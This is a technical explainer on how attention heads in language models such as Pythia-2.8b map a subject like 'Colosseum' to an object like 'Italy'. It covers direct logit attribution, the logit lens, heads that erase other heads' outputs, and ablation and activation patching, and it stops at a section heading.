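# Attention heads that map subjects to objects in language models' factual recall

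## Factual prompts, attention heads and logits

Given the text "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the open language model Pythia-2.8b gives its highest score to "Italy". The prompt never mentions Italy, so the link between the building and the country must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer such models, have traced part of that link to attention heads, the units of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to a later one. Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and add a vector that raises the score of "Italy". All such heads are called "subject-to-object heads" in this report.

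Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this prompt and recorded how other candidate answers ranked. Albania came second, Rome third, Egypt fourteenth, Greece sixteenth and "ancient" thirty-fourth. The high-ranking candidates include both wrong countries and other things that are true of the Colosseum, and an account of the mechanism should explain their ranks as well as the top answer.

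A fact of this kind has a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an object (Italy). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it as a tuple (s, r, o); many other papers call the object the "attribute". The subject is what the fact is about, which may not be the grammatical subject. In "The country that contains the Colosseum is", the grammatical subject is "country", but the subject of the fact is still the Colosseum. The two positions in the prompt that matter most are the last subject token, which is the final token of the subject's name, and the final position, which is the last token of the whole prompt. The model's prediction comes from the final position, which is "of" in the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of".

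### From text to logits

Pythia and the GPT models are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token from the text so far. A token is a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Unusual names split into several tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), for example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". The last subject token, "nea", doesn't identify anyone by itself, so the model has to combine the tokens before it can use any fact about Mennea.

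Each token selects a vector from a table, the embedding matrix. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's place in the text. From then on every position has its own running vector, and each layer of the network adds to it:

`x_i(l) = x_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)`

Here x_i(l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a_i(l) is what the attention heads of that layer add, and m_i(l) is what the layer's MLP adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream through a matrix and adds its output back. A vector that layer 5 added is therefore still part of the sum at layer 40, unless something in between added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens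 of thousands in large ones, while a single head works in far fewer, often 64 or 128.

The MLP is a two-layer network with a nonlinearity between its weight matrices. It applies the same weights at every position and takes its input from that position alone. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which is one reason to doubt an account of factual recall that mentions only attention heads.

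After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

`p(t) = exp(logit_t) / Σ_u exp(logit_u)`

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If Italy's logit were 2 higher than Albania's, Italy would be e², or about 7.4, times as probable. A head that raises every country's logit by the same amount therefore doesn't make Italy more probable relative to Albania, but it does make both more probable relative to "ancient" and "the".

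The final vector is a sum and W_U acts on it linearly, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. However, transformers normalise the vector before they apply W_U (layer normalisation), and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the terms are not fully independent. Interpretability papers mostly treat this step as multiplication by a single number, which is a good approximation within one prompt and a slightly worse one when comparing prompts.

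### Why the subject has to travel through attention

Before any attention has taken place, the vector at the final position is the embedding of "of". An MLP there can transform that vector but gets no input from other positions, and the unembedding takes only the final position's vector. If someone cut every attention link into that position, the model would make the same prediction for any prompt of the same length that ended in "of", whether the prompt was about the Colosseum or pasta. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point with a transformer that has no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

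So information about the Colosseum reaches the final position through attention, but it can take more than one step. A head in an early layer could move the information from "Colosseum" to "country", and a later head could move it from "country" to "of". Chughtai and colleagues warn that models do store information on intermediate tokens, and that attributing a contribution to the token it was last moved from can be misleading in longer texts.

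In these models, a mask also sets the attention weight on all later positions to zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When the network computes the vector at the last subject token, it therefore cannot use the words "is in the country of", which come later. Whatever it gathers about the Colosseum at that position cannot depend on whether the answer should be a country, a city or a building material. The last subject token is also the only subject position that can attend to the complete name, which is why Geva and colleagues concentrate on it.

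### What a head adds, and the two circuits behind it

In the standard description, an attention layer runs its heads in parallel, joins their results into one long vector and multiplies that vector by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so heads in one layer can be studied one at a time.

For a single head, with vectors written as rows, the output at position i is

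`h_i = Σ_j A_ij · (x_j W_V W_O) = Σ_j A_ij · (x_j W_OV)`

The sum runs over all positions j up to and including i. The vector x_j is the residual stream at the source position j as it enters the layer (after normalisation). The attention weights A_ij are positive and add up to one for each i. W_V compresses the source vector to the head's small dimension, W_O expands it again, and W_OV is the product of the two.

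Suppose a head at "of" places a weight of 0.8 on the last token of "Colosseum" and 0.2 on "Fact". Its output is then 0.8 times the transformed "Colosseum" vector plus 0.2 times the transformed "Fact" vector. Multiplying that output by W_U shows how much the head raises or lowers the logit for "Italy", a measurement called direct logit attribution. A large attention weight alone is weak evidence that a head matters, because heads often attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and the vector they transfer from that token tends to be small.

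That formula combines two separate calculations. The query-key (QK) circuit sets the weights A_ij. The head multiplies the vector at the destination by a matrix W_Q to get a query and the vector at each source by W_K to get a key. It then takes the dot product of the query and each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax over the source positions. The output-value (OV) circuit, which is W_OV followed by the unembedding, determines what the head adds given those weights.

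The QK circuit depends on both the source and destination tokens, while the OV circuit depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, save all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

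For example, the prompts "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" are identical up to the last subject token, so the vector there is identical too. A head that attends to that token transfers a vector with the same direction in both cases. The relation can change only the vector's size, through the query at "of". If the head's output favours both "Italy" and "Rome", a higher attention weight raises both logits, so something else, such as another head or a later MLP, has to separate them.

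Elhage and colleagues observed this limitation in one-layer models without MLPs. A head that raised "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" also raised "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one part of the head matched "keep" with the preposition, the other matched "keep" with the completion, and neither handled all three words together. Rome's third place in the ranking for Pythia-2.8b would be expected if something similar happens with facts, but we can't tell from a ranking which components produced it.

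In such one-layer models, the whole OV circuit can be written as a table with a row for every source token and a column for every output token. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 2.5 billion entries. Among the large entries, Elhage and colleagues found one that links "Israel" to "nes". When the current token is "K" and "Israel" appears earlier, a head raises the logit of "nes", the next fragment of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. The head therefore maps a subject to an object, in about the simplest model that could have such a head.

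The same shortcut doesn't work in larger models. By the time a head in the middle of the network attends to "Colosseum", many earlier heads and MLPs have added to the vector there. A table computed from the raw embedding would leave out these additions and could easily miss the fact. One of the main disputes about these heads is how much of the association is in their own weights and how much is already in the vectors they receive.

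### Copying what followed, or supplying something else

The best-known type of attention head, the induction head, continues repeated sequences rather than recalling facts. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the induction head predicts B. This takes two heads in successive layers. An earlier head, at B's position, attends one token back and adds information about A to B's vector. When A recurs, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to B and its OV circuit raises B's logit. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that one layer is not enough because B and the second A initially have no information in common for a head to match. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help,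 and the heads still attended to the right places.

An induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A subject-to-object head attends to the subject, such as "Colosseum", and raises the logit of a different token, such as "Italy". The OV circuit of a copying head maps each token roughly onto itself, while that of a subject-to-object head maps the subject's vector onto the direction of a different word. Copying is common, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were mainly copying, based on a statistic that checks whether groups of tokens raise their own logits. They caution that the statistic is imperfect, since a matrix can pass the test and still lower the logits of some of its input tokens.

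*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate case, in which heads attend to one item in the prompt and raise the logit of a related item. As in the Colosseum example, the two items differ, but here both are in the prompt.

### Recall and retrieval

That last case shows why it isn't enough to know where a head attends and which logits it raises. It also matters whether the model supplies the object from its weights, as in the Colosseum example, which is called recall, or finds it in the prompt, which is called retrieval. An example of retrieval is the prompt "Zelmar Tower stands in Italy. Zelmar Tower is in the country of". The tower is invented and no training text mentions it, so "Italy" can only come from the first sentence. Muşat and colleagues make a similar distinction about how models learn. In-weights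 learning encodes an association in the parameters, while in-context learning picks one up from the input without changing the parameters.

A model can output the same word whether it recalls a fact from training or copies it from the prompt. An attention head may also behave similarly in both cases, attending to a building's name and raising the logit for "Italy". If the prompt says that the Colosseum stands in Italy and then asks for its country, both sources give the same answer, so you can't tell from the answer which one the model used.

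Some prompts that look like tests of recall contain the answer. In "The Sydney Opera House is in the city of", the subject's name includes the object, "Sydney". Chughtai and colleagues wanted to avoid such prompts because they expected the model to solve them mostly with induction heads, although their summary of the dataset still lists the Sydney Opera House among the subjects for that relation. They also tried to avoid properties like the gender of "Michael", which can be inferred from the name without knowing anything about a particular person.

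### The prompts and models that researchers use

Much of the work on recall takes its prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test methods for editing a model's facts. It has 21,919 records, covering 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. The facts come from ParaRel, an earlier collection with hand-curated templates such as "{} plays the sport of", where "LeBron James" might fill the gap. Each record has the true object, a false one, two paraphrases of the prompt, and ten prompts about other subjects that share the true object. Researchers can use those ten prompts to check whether editing one fact has also changed facts about the other subjects.

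Studies of heads have mostly used the prompts without the editing. Geva and colleagues randomly sampled queries that each model answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Chughtai and colleagues wrote their own 106 prompts, covering ten relations, because they needed prompts with a single right answer and found the existing datasets unsuitable. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" can be correctly completed with either "Paris" or "France".

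Because researchers select prompts that the model answers correctly, the findings describe successful recall and reveal much less about how a model arrives at a wrong answer. Long objects are harder to measure because researchers generally score only the first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington". CounterFact also has about 27 subjects for every object, so a component that merely favours common answers can appear to respond to the subject. A sensible check is to compare the correct object with other objects of the same relation, such as Italy with Albania and Egypt, as Chughtai and colleagues do.

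Nearly all of this research needs full access to a model's weights and internal vectors, and most head-level studies use open models of roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, such as GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Pythia-2.8b and GPT-J (6 billion). Meng and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, but they measured whole layers and positions rather than individual heads. Experiments on small models can't settle whether roles are divided among individual heads in the same way in much larger ones.

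## Measuring how much a head raises the object's logit

Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates how much an attention head adds to the logit of an object, such as "Italy", by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding. Studies of subject-to-object heads usually start with DLA because a single run of the model gives a score for every head. But DLA measures only one of the ways a head can affect the answer, and it sometimes gives a high score to a head that contributes nothing.

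### Each head's share of a logit

After the last layer, the residual stream at the final position equals the starting embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs added there:

`x_final = x_0 + Σ h + Σ m`

Here h is the output of one head and m is the output of one MLP. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the logit of a token t is the dot product of x_final with u_t, which is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

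`logit_t = x_0·u_t + Σ h·u_t + Σ m·u_t`

The term h·u_t is the amount the head adds to the logit. It is positive if the head's vector points partly along Italy's column, negative if it points partly the other way, and zero if the two are at right angles, however long the head's vector is.

In practice, the model applies a final LayerNorm before the unembedding:

`LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β`

In this formula μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Most of this causes no trouble. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, γ can go into the unembedding, and β adds a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever the prompt. The division by σ is harder, since σ depends on the whole vector, including the head you want to measure. The usual solution is to run the model once, save σ, and treat it as a constant:

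`DLA_t(h) = (γ ⊙ (h − μ_h) / σ) · u_t`

If the product is 12 before the division and σ is 10, the head's share is 1.2. σ is computed from the complete final vector. Chughtai and colleagues write the formula as LayerNorm applied to the head's output, but taken literally, that would rescale every head's output to about the same size, and a tiny output could score as high as a large one.

With σ saved in this way, the shares (plus the embedding and the fixed terms) add up to the model's actual logit. Subtracting a head's share doesn't give the exact logit the model would produce without that head, because removing the head's vector from the sum also changes σ. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the difference in GPT-2 Small by subtracting each head's output from the final vector, recomputing the LayerNorm, and comparing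 the change in the correct token's logit with the head's DLA. Over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect.

Part of the gap may be harmless. If a token's logit is 15 and removing some head lowers σ by 1%, the logit rises by about 0.15 even if the head's vector is unrelated to that token. The change in σ rescales all the other logits too, so it affects the model's confidence but has little effect on the order of the candidates. Within one prompt, σ is the same for every head and can't affect their ranking. It can affect comparisons between prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues mention it as one source of variation in their scores.

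Baroni and colleagues also replaced σ with a fixed average in every LayerNorm of GPT-2, one at a time, fine-tuning the model between replacements. The resulting models predict text only slightly worse than the originals, and in GPT-2 Small the error of DLA fell to zero. They recommend some caution in using these models as stand-ins for the originals, since the internals are similar but not identical.

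### Compared with what?

Even an exact share can mislead, because only the differences between logits affect the prediction. Chughtai and colleagues therefore use mean-centred logits, subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary from each logit. This is equivalent to replacing u_t with u_t − ū, where ū is the average column of the unembedding. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) combines this centring, γ and the size of the final vector in a single formula for each component's contribution.

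You can also compare the answer's logit with that of one alternative. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, gave GPT-2 Small the text "A report about the Impressionists". The model assigned "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a gap of 3.1 in logits (e^3.1 is about 22, the ratio of the two probabilities). They then measured how much each earlier token contributed to that gap, which is a clearer question than why the model predicted "has" out of 50,000 tokens.

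The result depends on which rival you choose, though. Chughtai and colleagues make this point about Wang and colleagues (2022), who studied prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Wang and colleagues scored components by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This isolates how the model picks between the two names, but the effect of any component that raises names in general cancels out. Similarly, the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "Spain" would hide a head that raises all countries equally, while centred logits would still show its effect.

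### The logit lens

DLA is a finer version of an older technique, the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Here you take the whole residual stream after some layer l and apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding as if the model ended there:

`lens_l = LN(x_l) W_U`

At the last layer, this gives the model's actual logits. At earlier layers it gives a provisional ranking, so you can see, for instance, at which layer "Italy" first reaches the top, but not which component put it there. If you hold σ fixed, the change in the lens's logits from one layer to the next equals the combined DLA of that layer's heads and MLP.

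The lens and DLA both treat a vector from the middle of the network as if it were already in a form the unembedding can decode. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network but poor earlier. Oskin tested it on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small by checking whether the output of one mid-network component matched what a later component responds to. The correlation was −0.02 when the unembedding was used to interpret the output, and +0.28 when both sides were expressed in the later layer's representation. So even if "Italy" ranks low in the lens at a middle layer, the vector may still contain the information in another form.

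One remedy is the tuned lens, which Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) apply to single heads in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. For each layer, the lens has a trained linear map and constant that convert the residual stream into a vector, which the unembedding then turns into approximately the model's final prediction. The drawback is that the score then depends partly on a map trained after the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces another lens, the Jacobian lens, which is meant to identify what a model is about to express in words at any point in its processing.

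### Which token did the share come from?

A head at the final position usually attends to several tokens at once, and a single DLA score lumps them together. Chughtai and colleagues split it up. As the previous section described, a head's output is a weighted sum over source positions, so its share of a logit is also a sum, with one term for each position j:

`DLA_t(h, j) = A_ij · (x_j W_OV · u_t) / σ`

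Here i is the final position, x_j is the normalised vector at source position j, and A_ij is the attention weight. I have left out γ and the subtraction of the mean to keep the formula short. Summing the terms over the subject's tokens gives the subject's part of the share, and summing over the relation's tokens gives the relation's part. The paper uses the ratio between the two parts to sort heads into subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads.

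Their clearest example is head L22H15 (layer 22, head 15) in Pythia-2.8b, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The table also includes their results for a baseball player and an American football player.

| Subject | Candidate token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| Michael Jordan | games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
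| Mike Trout | baseball | 0.522 | 0.603 | 1.127 |
| Tom Brady | football | 0.893 | 0.561 | 1.456 |

The two parts for "basketball" add up to 1.423, and the remaining 0.004 presumably comes from the prefix "Fact:". The subject's part for "games" is the total minus the relation's part.

Most of the head's contribution to the "basketball" logit comes from the words "plays the sport of", but those words raise "games" by 0.056 more. The name "Michael Jordan" raises "basketball" by about 0.125 more than "games", which leaves "basketball" ahead by 0.073. The head therefore makes "basketball" only about 8% more probable relative to "games" than it would otherwise be, which is too little to explain a confident prediction on its own. The name's contribution is also not very specific to Jordan's sport, since it raises "football" by 0.354 and "soccer" by 0.336.

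In the relation column, "basketball" ranks second for Jordan, "baseball" second for Trout and "football" first for Brady, even though all three prompts have the same relation, "plays the sport of". The relation's words alone can't explain these differences. Chughtai and colleagues think that earlier parts of the model had already moved information about the player onto the relation's tokens, although they say that they did not study this rigorously.

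For the Colosseum prompt, head L23H22 adds 0.960 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject and 0.304 from the relation, and 1.257 in total. It adds 0.722 and 0.220 to the logit of "Rome", and 0.938 in total. The head raises Rome's logit about three quarters as much as Italy's, so it is at least one component behind Rome's high place in the model's ranking.

It also helps to measure a head's effect on the whole vocabulary, not just on the correct answer. Another head, L17H30, adds 0.782 to the logit of "basketball" on the Jordan prompt, but it adds 1.716 to "players", and "basketball" ranks thirty-fifth among the tokens it raises. The authors describe it as a head for players and things that one can play. Scores for the correct answer alone would suggest that it retrieves Jordan's sport.

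Other researchers have since used the same kind of split for different purposes. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how much two groups of input tokens contribute to the next token's logit.

### Why the attention weight is not enough

For a single source token, the formula multiplies how much the head attends to the token by how far the vector it takes from that token points towards the answer. A plot of attention weights shows only how much the head attends to each token.

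Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage where the correct answer is the name "Yuki". One head has an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to Yuki's column in the unembedding, so its share is about zero. The other has a weight of 0.08 but a share of 1.3, so ranking the heads by attention would pick the wrong one.

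Attention weights work better as a measure for heads that copy. If a head copies whatever it attends to, and it attends to the answer token, a higher weight means it contributes more to the answer's logit. That doesn't hold for a subject-to-object head, so you have to check what the head adds. Gema and colleagues built a method for finding heads on this principle, and a later section covers its results on answers that are in the prompt.

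### What happens after the head

Direct logit attribution (DLA) counts only the direct path from a head to the logits, as if the head's output stayed unchanged in the residual stream until the unembedding. It leaves out the effect of later components that use this output, which is sometimes the main reason the head matters.

The simplest case is a head that works at another position, such as one that moves information from "Colosseum" to "country" for a later head to pick up. The model may depend on this head completely, but its DLA for "Italy" is zero because it adds nothing at the final position.

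DLA can also miss the effect of a head at the final position. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies why language models write plus instead of minus, or the reverse, in mathematical work. In a Gemma model, the late heads had a DLA of exactly zero, but on one of the tasks removing them still changed the wrong sign's lead over the correct one, because they acted through later MLPs. A head involved in factual recall could do the same, for instance by adding a vector that has no direct effect on the logit for "Italy" but that a later MLP converts into one that raises it.

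Gema and colleagues sort the possible errors in direct logit attribution (DLA) by whether a better lens could fix them. A fixed linear correction such as the tuned lens can, in principle, account for later heads that regularly amplify or cancel a direction, but no linear correction can capture what an MLP does, because the MLP's effect depends on the rest of its input. When they tried the tuned lens on Gemma-3-27B, the highest-scoring heads stayed in roughly the same late layers (35 to 60), and two heads in layer 11 that plain DLA had ranked too low also appeared.

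They also compared their score, which builds on DLA, with a causal test. The test takes one head's output from a run with the relevant sentence in the prompt and inserts it into a run without that sentence. The two methods shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and only three in Gemma-3-12B. Some of the disagreement may come from the test, since changing one head at a time can miss heads that back each other up. The task was also retrieval from a long text rather than recall. Still, I would not assume that the ten heads with the highest DLA are the ten that matter most.

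### Heads that erase other heads

DLA can also be wrong in the other direction and credit a head for a contribution that is erased before it reaches the output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints of such erasing, which might free up room in the stream.

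The head is L0H2, in the first layer. To see what became of its output b, the researchers measured how much of it was present in a later vector a:

`PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²`

A value of 1 means that a contains all of b, and 0 means that it contains none. A component that adds the exact opposite of b scores −1. The value for L0H2's output stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then dropped to 0.12 in the attention step of the third layer (numbered 2). Six of the eight heads in that layer added vectors in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of L0H2's output at the median.

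To test whether that was a coincidence, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the value inputs of those later heads, so that the heads could no longer copy and negate it. The erasing mostly stopped, and the ratio after that attention step was 0.91 instead of 0.12, which showed that the later heads were responding to L0H2.

The total is still right because it includes both L0H2's positive DLA and the erasing heads' negative DLA. But the DLA of any one of these heads can be misleading on its own. Across samples of training text, L0H2's DLA had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the erasing heads' DLA that depended on L0H2. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

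To show how this could mislead a researcher, they searched for tokens whose unembedding columns lined up with L0H2's output and wrote prompts to match. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model correctly predicts "bottom" ahead of "top", and DLA attributes a good part of that preference to L0H2. Then they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. L0H2's score hardly changed, though it should have collapsed if the head were using the cupboard sentence to work out the answer. The head adds much the same output whatever the text is, and they had chosen the prompt so that this output would seem to help work out the answer. Four other heads with high DLA scores on these prompts did lose their scores when their inputs changed.

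This finding concerns one head in one small model, as the paper acknowledges. It may be less of a concern for head L22H15 in Pythia-2.8b, which comes much later in its network, so fewer layers remain that could erase its output. Its scores also change sensibly from Jordan to Trout to Brady, which is the kind of check that L0H2 failed. I would be more suspicious of high scores in the first few layers. Gema and colleagues found several high-scoring heads in layer 0 of Gemma-3-12B, but their causal test did not pick them out. They could not tell whether the DLA scores were an artefact or whether other heads had compensated for the missing ones.

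Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, because the effect of a head that always pushes the logits in the same direction then tends to cancel out. They also recommend adding a causal test.

Cancellation is common beyond this head. Oskin counted contributions in 18 models at a finer scale, treating each MLP neuron and each channel of a head as a separate component. The contributions that lowered the predicted token's logit were, at the median, seven times as large as the net sum that carried the prediction. A single prediction seems to rest on thousands of components if you ignore the signs, but the number falls to dozens when measured against the net sum.

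A claim such as "this head supplies 10% of the logit" depends heavily on which total is used as the denominator. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, calculated percentages without several components that lowered the logit. Oskin regards most of the opposing contributions as housekeeping. This may be right, but the sum alone isn't enough to distinguish housekeeping from a component whose function is to suppress a wrong answer. Oskin's results also exclude the Pythia models, because the method assumes that attention and MLP layers run one after the other, and in Pythia they run in parallel.

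### Tracing contributions further back

In the Jordan example, some of the credit that went to "plays the sport of" should have gone to "Michael Jordan", because information had moved between positions before the head attended to them. Ferrando and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method called ALTI-Logit.

It begins with the same split as before, giving each position at each layer a score for how much it added to the logit through attention. If every position contained information only about its own token, you could add up the scores over the layers and stop there. Since positions mix, the method estimates the mixing as well. It treats each vector in a layer as a weighted average of the vectors in the layer before:

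`x_i(l) ≈ Σ_j c_ij(l) · x_j(l−1)`, with the weights c_ij adding up to one

Multiplying these tables of weights, layer by layer, gives an estimate of how much of each vector comes from each original token. The method then divides each position's score among the original tokens in those proportions. In the paper's example, one position adds 10 to a logit and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

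ALTI-Logit was tested on grammar and on prompts like the one about John and Mary, where it is clear which earlier word should decide the answer. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for example, "report" decides the verb "has". Both ALTI-Logit and the simpler version that doesn't correct for mixing identified the right word more reliably than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. The correction helped mainly when the deciding word was far from the prediction.

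I think the method has a weakness for facts that these tests wouldn't show, because it uses the same proportions for every candidate answer. If it attributed a quarter of the vector at "sport" to "Jordan", it would assign "Jordan" a quarter of that position's support for both "basketball" and "games". But the name is presumably the reason for the first and has little to do with the second. The token scores also leave out what the MLPs add at the final position.

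Newer methods try to trace a logit back through the whole network. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) decomposes the vector behind a prediction of Llama 3.2 3B with a "detached Jacobian", which treats the model's computation on one particular input as a linear map. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) passes credit for a logit backwards from component to component. On 200 prompts of the John and Mary kind, it scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the scores with a full causal test of each head. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the test results, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The complete rankings agreed much less (0.39), mostly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was close to noise. Target propagation also misses heads that suppress an answer.

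## Testing a head by removing or replacing its output

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is calculated from a finished run of the model, so it can't show what the model would have predicted without the head. As the previous section showed, DLA can overestimate the effect of a head whose output is later erased and underestimate the effect of one that acts through a later MLP. Researchers test a head's effect by changing its output partway through a run, letting the later layers recompute, and measuring how much the object's logit changes.

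McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two terms from causal inference to keep these cases apart. The total effect of replacing a head's output is the change in the logit when everything after the head recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original value:

`TE = logit(head replaced, later components recomputed) − logit(original run)`

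`DE = logit(head replaced, everything else held fixed) − logit(original run)`

If the replacement adds nothing to the object's logit, the direct effect is the negative of the head's DLA. Measuring the total effect requires running the model again.

### What to put in the head's place

Replacing a component's output to see how the prediction changes is called ablation, and the replacement determines what the experiment tests.

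| Ablation | The head's new output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What does the model predict if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of reference prompts | What does it predict without the information that varies across those prompts? |
| Resample | The head's output on another prompt | What does it predict if this head's information comes from a different text? |

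Zero ablation is the simplest method but also the crudest. A head may add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may have learned to depend on it. Setting the head's output to zero would then do damage unrelated to the Colosseum. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 Small, perhaps for this reason, and used mean ablation instead.

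The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts you average over. If you average a head's output over "The Louvre is in the country of" and similar prompts about other landmarks, the average keeps the information that a country comes next but loses the landmark. An average over ordinary text would lose both. Wang and colleagues used prompts that ended in a choice between two names. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, so that the grammar stayed the same. An average may also resemble nothing the head ever produces. For example, if the head's outputs for the Louvre and the Kremlin are equally long but point in different directions, their average is shorter than either.

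Resample ablation inserts a vector that the head actually produces on another prompt, but the rest of the residual stream still comes from the original prompt, so the combination may be one that no prompt would create. The results are also noisy. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts for each test and found that the effect varied a lot between replacements. A resampled output can also add support for a rival answer. For example, a vector from a prompt about the Louvre removes support for "Italy" and adds support for "France".

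Zero, mean and resample ablation all tend to shrink the final vector, which changes the scaling factor in the last LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was highest. The scaling factor fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct contribution to that logit was positive.

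### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, chosen to differ from the original in one respect. For example, the two prompts might be "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", both of which the model completes correctly.

1. Run the model on the Italy prompt and save each head's output.
2. Run it on the France prompt, but replace one head's output at the final position with the saved output from the Italy run.
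3. Let the later layers recompute, and compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the ordinary France run.
4. Repeat for the other heads.

If "Paris" falls and "Rome" rises, the head's output depends on which country the prompt names. A head that raises the logits of capital cities in general produces much the same vector in both runs, so swapping its output changes little. This explains why performance did not fall on average when Chughtai and colleagues patched the top relation heads in their study, even though those heads have high DLA. They conclude that these heads don't depend on the subject, though the heads can still contribute to the answer.

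Different pairs of prompts isolate different components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find the components that select which property the model recalls. Pairing the English prompt with an Italian translation would find the components that track the language.

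Patching can be done in two directions. Inserting a head's Italy output into the France run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the original output was necessary for "Paris". Inserting its France output into the Italy run, which they call denoising, tests whether that output is sufficient to restore "Paris". The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply "Paris" alone, noising one of them does little because the other still works, while denoising one may be enough to restore the answer. If a later component needs both heads, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

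*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model, in which each patch alone can flip an answer that no single ablation flips. Suppose two heads each put "Rome" 0.5 logits ahead of "Paris", for a total lead of 1. Removing either head leaves "Rome" 0.5 ahead. But if you patch one head by replacing its output with a vector that puts "Paris" 0.8 ahead, "Paris" wins by 0.3. A patch can have a larger effect than the head's own contribution because it removes support for one answer and adds support for the other.

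A successful denoising patch is also weak evidence about where the fact is stored, because the inserted output comes from a run in which every earlier component processed "France". The patch would still succeed if early MLPs at the word "France" had already computed "Paris" and the head only transferred it.

### How to measure the change

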